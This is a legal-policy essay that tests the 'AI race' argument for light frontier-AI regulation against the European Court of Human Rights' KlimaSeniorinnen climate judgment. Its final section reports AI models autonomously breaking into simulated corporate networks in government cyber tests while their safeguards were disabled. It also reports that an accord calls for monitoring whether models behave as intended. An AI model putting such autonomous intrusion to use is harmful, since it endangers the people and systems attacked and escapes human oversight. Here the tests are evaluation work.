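# The AI race as a defence for weak regulation, tested against the KlimaSeniorinnen judgment

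## The race argument and the human rights law it is tested against

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, first in the United States and later in China. Governments disagree about how strictly the law should control this work. Some that favour light rules doubt the dangers, and some trust the companies to manage them. Others make the race argument that, even if the dangers are real, strict rules at home would be useless or worse because rival states would build the same systems anyway.

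States with modest emissions have a similar excuse for weak climate policy. They argue that they need not cut their emissions because the cuts would make no visible difference to a global problem. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this "drop in the ocean" argument in April 2024 in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, a case brought by an association of older Swiss women over their government's weak climate policy. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because a lead in AI might give another country power over Switzerland, whereas emitting carbon dioxide does not.

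### What governments have said

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, put the race argument bluntly on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for American Progress, quotes the remark and urges the two countries to negotiate over the speed of AI development. In June, Bessent had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). At an event hosted by the news site Breitbart in September, he said that if China pulled away "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026).

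President Trump made the race argument on 13 September, a day after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down. Asked about Amodei's call, Trump said the United States was leading China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", as ABC News reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He allowed that there could be guardrails but named none. Two weeks later he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that the people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). In the same remarks he compared fears about AI to fears about global warming and called both hoaxes.

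Those are two separate arguments. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax doesn't need the race argument, since there would be nothing to regulate even if China did not exist. Only someone who accepts the danger needs it, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, is a better example of such a person. Johnson told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures", but that losing the American edge to China "would be a national security threat". Later in September he opposed both a moratorium and what he called hyper-regulation "because we'll lose the race to China", as KSL reported in *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

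Instead of binding rules, Washington adopted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks. Companies should run internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether they break into outside computer systems. A separate internal team should check that those controls work. An outside auditor should check them again, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems found. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn all this into law. For now the accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

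The signatories and the White House read the accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated the work as finished. The accord is better evidence of the policy that the race argument supports than of the argument itself. Trump made the argument on the morning of the signing, when he said he did not want to govern AI jointly with President Xi Jinping because that would make it harder for American companies to outdo Chinese ones.

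The US government has intervened in AI more than its rhetoric suggests. In June 2026 it took two of Anthropic's most advanced models off the market for a couple of weeks, fearing that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to rely on export control law because no AI safety statute existed, as Garekar explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). The Center for American Progress goes further and describes a "secret, de facto licensing system" for frontier models. By November Bessent himself was preparing a dialogue with China that would cover testing advanced models before release, and the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government that believes in the race can therefore still restrain its own companies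 when it sees a security reason.

Unlike these American officials, British ministers answer to the European Court of Human Rights, and on 6 December 2026 one of them made a version of the argument. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, told the BBC that slowing frontier AI was "not something any one country could pass a law for", as quoted in Faisal's *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (2026). He noted that the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China. He also rejected a legal duty on companies to submit models for independent testing before release. His main worry, Constantin reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026), was that Britain could lose "access to the frontier models" if it legislated. Officials also feared that if Britain created a new regulator, the UK's AI Security Institute, the state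 body that tests such models, could lose its early access to American systems.

Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (also reported in Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*), but he did not claim that Britain should do nothing. Britain intends to press for international rules during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). In September, the minister for AI had written to a parliamentary committee that the government's "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people and that it was considering the full range of interventions (Narayan, 2026). That letter is hard to reconcile with a flat refusal to legislate three months later, unless ministers think that legislation would make the British public less safe.

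Some in Parliament think the opposite. Its joint committee on human rights called in September for a single, independent, statutory AI oversight body. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

### Four claims under one name

Politicians tend to run several claims together when they invoke the race. Four of them matter here, and they have different logical shapes.

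The small-share claim is that a state's own contribution to the danger is too small to matter. Reynolds came close to making this claim when he said that no single country could legislate the problem away.

The substitution claim is that whatever one state or firm gives up, another will produce instead. Bessent's "because the Chinese won't pause" is most naturally read as a claim of this kind. A state can make it even if its own contribution is very large.

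The relative-power claim is that a state which restrains itself loses influence, wealth or military strength relative to its rival. "Whoever wins AI wins" is its purest form.

The dangerous-leader claim is that the world, or the state's own population, will be in more danger if the rival leads. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana made a crude version of this claim in March 2026, saying that if the Chinese win, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us", according to a Breitbart article that his office republished as *Exclusive* (2026).

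A little algebra shows how they differ. Suppose that strict rules in one state would remove an amount of danger *h* to its people. Rivals then put back some fraction *s* of that amount by building what the state gave up. The shift in relative power adds a further danger *e*. The net gain in safety from strict rules is

*h*(1 − *s*) − *e*

The small-share claim is that *h* is tiny next to the total danger. The substitution claim is that *s* is close to 1, so almost none of the gain remains. The last term, *e*, is the security externality, which is the change in danger to a state's own people when its restraint causes a rival to gain or lose relative power. For *e* to be large, both of the remaining claims must be true: that power shifts to the rival, and that the rival is likely to use it in ways that hurt people.

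To illustrate with invented numbers, if strict rules remove 10 units of danger, but rivals add back 4 and the power shift adds 3, the public is still 3 units safer. If rivals instead add back 9, the public is 2 units worse off.

Only the small-share claim resembles the drop-in-the-ocean argument. According to both, acting would help a little, but not enough to be worth the trouble. According to the substitution claim, acting would not help on balance. Together, the two claims about power can imply that acting does net harm, so that a state protects its people by regulating less. A court could reject the small-share claim without deciding whether *e* is large.

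The claims also suit different states. The United States can hardly plead a small share when its president says it leads China by a lot, so it has to rely on the claims about substitution and power. Britain, by contrast, builds few of the systems in question and can plausibly say that its own rules would barely affect the global total.

Reynolds's worry about access doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. The worry is that foreign suppliers might restrict Britain's access to their models if it legislates. The danger would then come from British hospitals, companies and security services lacking the best tools, or from British testers seeing new models too late. This risk should count against regulating. But it doesn't depend on China overtaking anyone, and Reynolds described it as a possibility ("if you were to take a regulatory, a legal step") without saying how likely it was.

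The relative-power claim is the weakest of the four in human rights law when it stands alone. The law protects people, and a state that falls from first place to second does not expose anyone to harm by that fact alone. Before the September talks, Chinese state television similarly called for "a distinction between what constitutes a genuine security threat" and mere technological competition, in a translation that the Center for American Progress quotes. The distinction is useful, even though Beijing has its own reasons for wanting it.

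### What the Convention requires

The European Convention on Human Rights is a 1950 treaty. People who believe that a member state has violated their rights can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, normally after they have tried the national courts. Two of the Convention's articles matter most for dangerous technology. Article 2 requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence, and the Court has for decades read it to cover pollution that seriously affects people's health or their lives at home. Examples include fumes from a waste-treatment plant in *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994) and pollution from a steelworks in *Fadeyeva v. Russia* (2005).

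The Convention places no duties directly on private companies, so a person harmed by a company's AI system cannot sue the company in Strasbourg. They can complain that the state failed to prevent the harm, for instance by failing to regulate the industry properly. Lawyers call the state's duty to take steps to protect people, including from private actors, a positive obligation. Most rights only require the state to leave people alone. The Council of Europe's *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*, part of a handbook on human rights and AI, applies positive obligations to the whole life of an AI system. It says states should protect people through effective regulation and oversight, and by requiring companies to check how their activities affect human rights. It also includes procedural duties, such as studying risks before authorising an activity and telling the public about dangers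 that have not yet materialised.

A state is responsible for harm caused by a company only if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real risk and their failure is linked to the harm. For that link, the Court uses the lenient real-prospect test, under which a state is responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures that could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm. The test's wording comes from *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002), in which social services had failed to protect four children from an abusive stepfather. It was enough that a chance of reducing the abuse had been lost, and the children did not have to prove that the abuse would have stopped if officials had done their job. Partial substitution is therefore a poor defence for the race argument, because a measure still had a real prospect of mitigating the danger if rivals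 would put back only half of it.

The limit on these duties comes from *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). In 1988 a London teacher who had become fixated on a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot him and his father, killing the father. The family said the police had had plenty of warning. The Court held that Article 2 can require the authorities to protect a person from the criminal acts of someone else. But it said judges must not read the duty so as to impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, because human conduct is unpredictable, policing a modern society is difficult, and the authorities have to choose how to spend limited resources. The Court found no breach of Article 2 because the family could not show that the police knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to life.

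*Osman* was about an operational decision, whether to protect particular people from a particular man. Regulation of frontier AI belongs with a different group of cases, which ask whether the state had an adequate legal framework for a dangerous activity. The leading one is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), where methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried the slum houses beside it, two years after an expert report had warned of this danger. The Court found a violation of Article 2. It applied the burden rule there too, so the rule covers regulation as well as policing. A government making the race argument would most likely rely on this rule, and could say that strict AI regulation would weaken security so much that it would be a disproportionate burden. But the rule developed from the limits of police forces and public budgets, and extending it to the ambitions of a rival power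 would be new.

Governments also have a margin of appreciation, the room for judgment that the Court leaves to national authorities. It is generally wide for business regulation but narrows as the threat to the right becomes more serious. Where some individuals bear a heavy burden for the benefit of everyone else, the state has to justify this with "detailed and rigorous data". A Council of Europe handbook concludes that the margin for AI "could be significantly limited" where systems present serious risks to human rights. The handbook does not bind judges, but its conclusion is consistent with the direction of the pollution cases.

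Article 8 also helps a government worried about a race because its second paragraph includes national security and the country's economic well-being among the aims that can justify interfering with private life. The Court has said that these aims can carry some weight when it decides how much protection a state owes. Article 2 has no such list, only narrow exceptions for the use of force, so a government that wanted to weigh national security against a risk to life would have to rely on the burden rule or the margin of appreciation.

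### Which states these treaties bind

The Convention binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Global powers outside the Council are bound, if at all, by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966. Its Article 6 protects the right to life in terms similar to those of Article 2 of the Convention.

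| State | European Convention | Article 6 of the Covenant |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members, including the UK | Bound | Bound |
| United States | Not a party | Bound since 1992 |
| China | Not a party | Signed in 1998, has not ratified |
| Russia | Bound until 16 September 2022 | Bound; the Soviet Union ratified in 1973 |

Russia left the Convention system on 16 September 2022 because the Council of Europe had expelled it over the invasion of Ukraine. The Court can still judge what Russia did before that date, but not what it has done in AI since.

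The United States attached a reservation to Article 6 of the Covenant, but it concerns the death penalty and does not affect the duty to protect life from private dangers. Enforcement is the bigger problem. The United States declared on ratification that the Covenant's main articles are not self-executing, so people cannot rely on them directly in American courts. It also never accepted the procedure for individual complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant. In 2018 the committee said that Article 6 requires states to take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private companies, provided the measures do not impose disproportionate burdens. This is much the same balance as in *Osman*. The committee said the duty also covers companies whose activities at home foreseeably endanger lives abroad. Its readings are authoritative but not binding,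 and the United States has long held that its duties under the Covenant do not extend beyond its own borders.

As a signatory, China has only a general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The rival usually cited in the race argument therefore has the weakest legal obligation to protect life from frontier AI. Most of the states with the strongest obligation, including Britain, build little of it.

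The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, which it opened for signature in 2024. The treaty is of limited use here because it lets states exempt activities that protect their national security interests, though they must still respect their other human rights obligations.

None of the judgments that the Council of Europe cites for applying the Convention to AI addresses the race argument, though a national court somewhere may have ruled on it. The cited judgments concern subjects such as gold mines, asbestos, aircraft noise and North Sea divers, so any account of how Strasbourg would treat the argument has to reason from other industries. For the plea that other states will cause the harm anyway, the closest judgment is *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

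## What KlimaSeniorinnen held about the conduct of other states

### The case and its outcome

*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2024, began in November 2016, when an association of older women and four of its members asked the Swiss authorities to cut the country's emissions faster. The association has more than 2,000 members, whose average age is 73. Heatwaves are particularly dangerous for older people. One of the four women, who wore a pacemaker, said she had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room in August 2015. Another said she stayed at home all day with the blinds down whenever it was very hot. The Swiss courts never decided whether the country's climate policy was good enough, so in 2020 the women took their complaint to the European Court.

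Switzerland's record was poor even by its own standards. Its climate law required emissions in 2020 to be 20% below their 1990 level, although a 2009 government assessment had found that industrialised countries needed to cut by 25–40%. Between 2013 and 2020, Swiss emissions averaged only about 11% below the 1990 level. Voters rejected a stricter law in a referendum in June 2021. Parliament then extended the old law to 2024 and passed a new one whose interim targets start in 2031, which left 2025 to 2030 without any targets. The government had also never set a carbon budget, which would limit the total the country could still emit.

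On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated Article 8. It also held unanimously that the Swiss courts had violated the association's right of access to a court. The judges doubted that the shortcomings in Swiss policy were life-threatening enough for Article 2 to apply, and agreed unanimously that they didn't need to decide whether it did. Their statements about other states therefore strictly concern Article 8, though they added that the principles under the two articles are very largely the same.

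Only the association won on Article 8. The Court set an especially high bar for individuals who complain about climate policy. They must show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection. The Court accepted that heatwaves had harmed the women's quality of life, but thought reasonable precautions could deal with the effects on their health. An association must be lawfully established, exist to defend the rights of its members or other affected people, and genuinely represent them, but it need not show that any of those people could have brought the case alone. The Court justified this easier test by the special features of climate change, including the burden on future generations. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), which concerned toxic waste that criminal groups had dumped and burned near Naples, the Court found a violation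 of residents' right to life but declined to extend the easier test for associations beyond climate cases.

### Relaxing the "but for" test

Switzerland defended itself with a version of the drop-in-the-ocean argument. The government told the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland produced only about 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and that only resolute action by all states could solve the problem. It said Swiss omissions could not "on their own" have caused the women's suffering.

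Courts commonly test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. If Switzerland had emitted nothing, Swiss summers would have been almost exactly as hot. The same is true of most other countries individually, so a strict "but for" test would give the odd result that hardly any of them is a cause of the warming they produce together.

In paragraph 439 the Court conceded that the link between one state's failings and the harm to its people is "necessarily more tenuous and indirect" than with a local source of pollution. But it refused to apply the "but for" test strictly. It reasoned that a state's duty in this field is to reduce the risk of harm, and that a state that neglects this duty increases that risk even if nobody can show that a particular heatwave would not have occurred without that neglect. The applicants still needed some causal link,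 as the Court had said in paragraph 438 that there must be "a relationship of causation" between the risk and the state's failure.

Even under the relaxed test, Switzerland could still argue that its share of global emissions was too small to matter and that the responsibility lay with the community of states. The Court addressed this defence in paragraph 441, noting that national courts had already rejected similar arguments. In the next three paragraphs it gave three answers of its own. They draw on different bodies of law, and each would need something different to succeed alone.

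### Shares under the climate treaties

Paragraph 442 starts from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which nearly all states negotiate about the climate. The treaty is based on "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that every state must act but more capable states must do more. States repeated the principle in the Paris Agreement of 2015 and endorsed it again at later summits. From this the Court concluded that each state has its own share of the work, which depends on what that state can do, whatever the others do or fail to do (the own-share rule). The Court added that a state should not "evade its responsibility" by pointing to other states, whether or not they belong to the European Convention. Switzerland therefore could not excuse itself by citing the emissions of France, which belongs to the Convention, or those of China or the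 United States, which do not.

On its own, this argument works only if a treaty divides up a common task and the defendant state has accepted that treaty, because the Court derived the own-share rule from the climate treaties. It described those treaties and then introduced the rule with the words "It follows, therefore".

The argument also needs some way to tell whether a state is doing its share. Scientists can estimate how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit for a given chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. The association divided this amount equally among the world's people and calculated that, for a 67% chance, Switzerland could emit 0.44 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards. Under its planned cuts, the country would use that up by around 2034. The government objected that there was no established method for working out a country's budget or its "fair share". The Court did not impose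 a figure, but it expected Switzerland to set targets and a budget, or an equivalent measure, in line with its climate commitments. It gave states only a reduced margin of appreciation in setting such goals, but a wide one in choosing how to meet them.

The scope of the sentence about not pointing to other states is less clear. It mentions no treaty, so a lawyer could argue that it applies to any danger that several states create together. It can be read more cautiously as restating the conclusion of the treaty argument, because it comes straight after the own-share rule and refers to a "responsibility" that the Court had just derived from the climate treaties. The difference matters a good deal for AI, because states have no comparable agreement on shares there.

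### When several states are at fault

In paragraph 443 the Court considered the general law on harm for which more than one state is responsible, citing its judgment in *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011). In that case, an Afghan asylum seeker had entered the European Union through Greece and travelled on to Belgium, which sent him back. Greece detained him in degrading conditions and then left him destitute on the street. The Court held Greece responsible for how it had treated him, and held Belgium responsible for exposing him to that treatment, even if Greece had done the worst of it.

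The Court also relied on the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drew up articles on state responsibility in 2001. According to its commentary on Article 47, when several states contribute to the same damage through separate wrongful conduct, each state's responsibility depends on its own conduct and obligations. The commentary gives the example of two British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. Yugoslavia appeared to have laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the damage because Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. Nobody suggested that Albania owed less because another state had laid the mines.

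This argument depends on the state having broken an obligation it already had, which need not come from a climate treaty. Albania had a duty to warn passing ships, and Belgium had a duty not to send people into degrading treatment. The rule stops a state from using the wrongs of others to excuse its own, but it can't establish that the state did wrong. If Switzerland had owed nobody a duty to cut emissions, the law on several responsible states would not have created one.

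The Court added that each state is responsible for what happens within its own territorial jurisdiction. On the same day, in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*, it rejected a complaint by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries because those countries had no jurisdiction over them. Together, the two rulings give a practical reason for the own-share rule. People can normally complain only about their own state, so if that state could excuse itself by pointing to the conduct of others, they would have no state left to complain about.

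### A real prospect of less harm

In paragraph 444, the Court addressed what it called the "drop in the ocean" argument, which it found "implicit" in the Swiss submissions. It answered with the real-prospect test, which requires only that reasonable measures had a real chance of preventing or reducing the harm. In support, it cited two 2014 judgments unrelated to climate.

In *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights considered sexual abuse at a two-teacher primary school in the diocese of Cork and Ross. The Irish state funded primary schools and set their curriculum, but the Catholic Church owned and ran most of them. In 1971 a parent told the priest who managed the school that the principal had sexually abused a child. The priest did not act on the complaint or report it to the police or the education department. In the first half of 1973 the principal assaulted Louise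 O'Keeffe, a young pupil, about 20 times during music lessons. He resigned that September after other parents came forward, but moved to another school and taught until 1995. In 1998 he pleaded guilty to 21 sample charges out of 386.

The Court accepted that the Irish authorities neither knew nor had reason to know about this particular man. But they knew from years of prosecutions that adults were abusing children, and they had still left most primary schools in private hands without an effective way for a state body to hear about abuse. School inspectors checked the teaching, and the official guidance was that parents should take complaints to the priest. By 11 votes to 6, the Court found a violation of Article 3, which forbids inhuman or degrading treatment. It was enough that proper action on the 1971 complaint could reasonably have been expected to prevent the abuse two years later,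 and O'Keeffe did not have to prove that a better system would have saved her.

*Bljakaj and Others v. Croatia* concerns the killing of a lawyer in Slatina on the morning of 22 March 2002. The killer, who had convictions for violence and threats against his family, went to the bank in tears, withdrew all his money and said that he was going to do something people would talk about. A bank manager alerted the police. Two officers visited him at home, where he threatened to kill himself, and then left. At 8.12 their superior told the duty officer to inform the hospital and social services, but the duty officer did so only at around 9.40. In the meantime, the man walked into the police station, told the duty officer that he would solve his problems himself, and left. About an hour later he shot and seriously injured his wife, killed the lawyer who was representing her in their divorce, and later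 killed himself.

Croatia argued that nobody could be certain a doctor would have sent the man to hospital, or that an earlier call would have prevented the killing. The judges agreed, but still found a violation of Article 2 because an earlier call would have given the doctor a chance to examine him, which could have changed the course of events. It also didn't matter whether the police could have identified the lawyer as a likely victim, since they had a duty to protect the public in general from a man who appeared dangerous.

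The Court had already used this lenient test before KlimaSeniorinnen, against Ireland and Croatia, which had each failed to control a private person. Both governments lost despite real doubt about what would have happened if they had acted. On its own, though, the test requires facts that the treaty argument does not. The applicant has to identify a reasonable measure that had a real prospect of reducing the harm. In the Irish case the measure was a proper channel for complaints, and in the Croatian case a prompt call to a doctor. Each could have prevented all of the harm in its case.

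Swiss emission cuts could not have prevented a heatwave, so the Court had to rely on the last words of the real-prospect test, "mitigating the harm". It did not say how little mitigation is enough. A country responsible for a thousandth of the emissions behind 1.5°C of warming has added roughly 0.0015°C. In assessing Switzerland's record, the Court looked at missed targets and gaps in the law, and did not try to calculate how much cooler Swiss summers would otherwise have been. It also said that in climate cases the test should be read in the light of the UN climate convention, under which states should take precautionary measures, so even this answer relies a little on a treaty.

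The answers can differ. If a state with very large emissions has left the climate treaties, the treaty argument no longer applies to it, but the real-prospect test applies with full force because its cuts would make a visible difference. A different problem arises if a state remains in the treaties but each tonne it cuts leads another country to emit a tonne more. The own-share rule still requires that state to do its share, since the rule takes no account of what others do, but the state has a serious defence under the real-prospect test because its cuts would mitigate nothing. Whether similar substitution happens with frontier AI is a question of fact.

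### The same defence before Dutch and German courts

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands had faced the small-share defence in *Urgenda*, in December 2019. The Dutch government had argued that its country's emissions were a small part of the world total and that cutting them would make little difference. The court still upheld an order, sought by the environmental foundation Urgenda, that the state cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. It relied on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention, so the Strasbourg court was later applying much the same law.

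The Dutch judges held that each country is responsible for its own part. One of their reasons was more political than anything in paragraphs 442 to 444. They reasoned that if courts accepted the defence, every country could avoid responsibility by pointing to its small share or to the failings of others. Rejecting it would let people hold each country to account and give the best chance that all of them would contribute. The judges also argued from physics that, because the world has a limited carbon budget, every cut leaves more room in it and "no reduction is negligible".

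Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reached a similar view in March 2021 in *Neubauer*, a case brought mainly by young people. It held that the country's climate law was partly unconstitutional because it did not say clearly enough how emissions would fall after 2030, which risked leaving the young with drastic restrictions later. The judges accepted that Germany could not stop climate change alone. They concluded that it therefore had to work for an international solution as well as cut its own emissions, and that it could not avoid responsibility by pointing to emissions elsewhere. In a passage that Judge Tim Eicke quotes in his separate opinion in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, they also reasoned that the Paris Agreement can work only if states trust one another. A state that does its part gives others reason to believe they won't be acting alone.

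Both courts thus expected restraint by one country to encourage restraint by others, or at least expected one country's excuses to encourage others to make their own. This is plausible for emissions, where no country gains much from another's cuts except a slightly cooler climate and perhaps some business. The race argument rests on the opposite prediction. The Strasbourg judges were wise not to base their own answer on a prediction about other states, because an own-share rule cannot depend on how others respond.

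### Eicke's objections

Eicke, the judge elected in respect of the United Kingdom, was the only one to vote against finding a violation of Article 8. He accepted the danger of climate change, writing that every tenth of a degree of warming increases the damage, but disagreed with the majority about what a human rights court can do about it.

One of Eicke's objections concerns the basis of the own-share rule. He thought it hard to reconcile the Convention, which sets a common minimum standard for all its members, with the climate treaties, which deliberately set different obligations for different states. The best reply is that a common standard can require different measures in different places. The rule against disproportionate burdens already allows for this, because what counts as disproportionate depends partly on a state's resources. Moldova and Switzerland can therefore owe their people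 the same effort to protect them but different emissions cuts.

Eicke also accused the majority of creating a new right. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had repeatedly proposed adding a right to a healthy environment to the Convention, and the member states had not agreed. Eicke thought their refusal was deliberate and that judges should not get round it by interpretation. This is a serious point about democratic consent, especially because Swiss voters had rejected one of the laws that might have filled the gap in the country's climate rules. But the Court was extending its older Article 8 cases on pollution that harmed people, not claiming to protect the environment for its own sake. Exempting the largest source of such harm because the member states had declined to adopt a broader right would have made an exception to that case law.

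Eicke also doubted that the Court was equipped for the job. Switzerland's latest report to the UN climate bodies ran to 297 pages, and 21 experts had reviewed the previous round. The Court could not review 46 countries in that detail. In this case, though, the judges did not need to, because the statutes showed that Switzerland had no interim targets for 2025 to 2030, and the government admitted that it had missed its target for 2020. The objection would be stronger if a state had a complete set of rules and the dispute was over whether they were strict enough.

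Eicke quoted the passage from *Neubauer* about trust to argue for caution. He reasoned that states had chosen a voluntary system in Paris, and that a court that turned their pledges into enforceable duties might disturb the cooperation that system depends on. The German judges had used the same point about trust to explain why their own state must act. Their use of it seems better, because other countries are more likely to lose trust in Switzerland if it misses its targets than if a court makes it set new ones. Still, Eicke was right that litigation takes years and can distract governments. The Swiss case took more than seven years from the first request to the judgment.

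On standing, Eicke argued that the majority had in effect allowed complaints on behalf of the public at large, which it said it was excluding. An association could now represent people who were not its members and who would have failed the test for individuals. The majority answered that if the rule were too strict, there might be no one who could challenge even obvious failures by a government. Eicke accepted that this could justify an exception if no individual could ever succeed, but he thought the four women had lost simply because their evidence was too weak.

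### Did the Court stretch its causation test?

Because of the standing ruling, the Court did not have to establish a causal link between Swiss policy and any particular woman's suffering. Eicke thought that, for Article 2, any causal link between a state's failure to combat climate change and a risk to someone's life was "plainly too remote".

Scholars had debated this before the judgment. In a 2022 exchange in the *European Journal of International Law*, Corina Heri argued that the Court could adapt its existing methods for dealing with risk. Alexander Zahar replied that human rights law was the wrong tool, because nobody can trace a particular person's harm to a particular state's emissions.

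The facts of *O'Keeffe* and *Bljakaj* lend some support to the sceptics. In each case there was a known victim, a known perpetrator, and a missed step that might have kept them apart. Cuts in Swiss emissions, by contrast, would almost certainly have helped, but only by a minute amount. A test designed for measures with a fair chance of preventing a large harm is not obviously suited to measures that would almost certainly prevent a tiny part of one.

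The best reply is that a tiny share of an enormous harm can still be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heat from climate change kills 100,000 people a year and that deaths are proportional to emissions. A country responsible for a thousandth of the emissions then accounts for about 100 deaths a year. It would be strange to dismiss these deaths merely because nobody can identify the victims. The test has always included mitigating harm as well as preventing it, and paragraph 439 had already described the duty as one of reducing risk.

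But the Convention itself weakens this reply. Switzerland owes its duties mainly to people on its own territory, who are about a thousandth of the world's population. If the 100 deaths were spread evenly over the world, about one every ten years would occur in Switzerland. After *Duarte Agostinho*, most of the victims elsewhere cannot bring a complaint against Switzerland in Strasbourg. A small state's emissions cuts protect its own people mainly as part of a common effort in which other states cut too. For a country of Switzerland's size, the real-prospect test therefore offers only weak support on its own, and the climate treaties, which organise that common effort, offer stronger support.

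## The case that a race excuses weaker regulation

Switzerland argued before the European Court of Human Rights only that cutting its emissions would make almost no difference. It never claimed that the cuts would make Swiss summers hotter. The strongest version of the race argument, by contrast, is that strict rules for frontier AI would leave people in more danger than weak ones, and that a government that regulates lightly is therefore doing its duty to protect them.

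The argument has five steps:

1. A state must protect its people from hostile powers as well as from its own companies.
2. Frontier AI gives whoever controls it military power and the ability to break into computer systems.
3. Strict rules slow the state that adopts them.
4. A rival without such rules then gains power relative to that state.
5. If the rival is likely to use this power to hurt people, strict rules can raise the total danger to the very people they should protect.

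Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, came close to making the whole argument when he ordered the armed forces to build AI into their systems. He stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people want. Unlike most politicians who invoke the race, Hegseth admitted one danger and weighed it against another.

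Human rights law supports the first step. In *Ilaşcu and Others v. Moldova and Russia* (2004), separatists with Russian backing had imprisoned four men in a part of Moldova that the Moldovan government did not control. The Court held that Moldova still had to use whatever diplomatic, economic and legal means it had to protect them. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the Court found that Russia had violated the right to life because its authorities had known that terrorists were planning an attack and had done too little to prevent the seizure of a school in Beslan, where more than 330 people died. Neither case concerned a contest over technology, but if a government must protect people from armed enemies, it would be odd to forbid it to consider those enemies when it writes its AI laws.

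### The evidence that frontier AI confers power

In April 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, became the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The institute then made harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. By December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of them, Zero Energy, in every run they completed, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

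The institute had spent five months on Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Its earlier simulations contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had none. GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 attempts, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its simulations before. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. These results fit the claim that even a small lead matters, although a pass-or-fail test can make a gradual improvement look like a sudden jump.

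Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of this result. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The disabled safeguards matter least for the race argument, because a state that controls a model can switch them off itself. The missing defenders matter more, because a foreign government that attacked a power company would normally face people trying to stop it, and the test does not show how much they would slow it down.

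The low price of each attempt may matter as much as the success rate. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that trying ten thousand solutions to a hard scientific problem used to be far too expensive. With AI, an attempt can be worthwhile even if its chance of success is a tiny fraction of a good human team's, so advantage may depend less on scarce experts and more on computing power. At the median cost in the British test, a thousand attempts would come to about $168,000, a trivial sum for a state.

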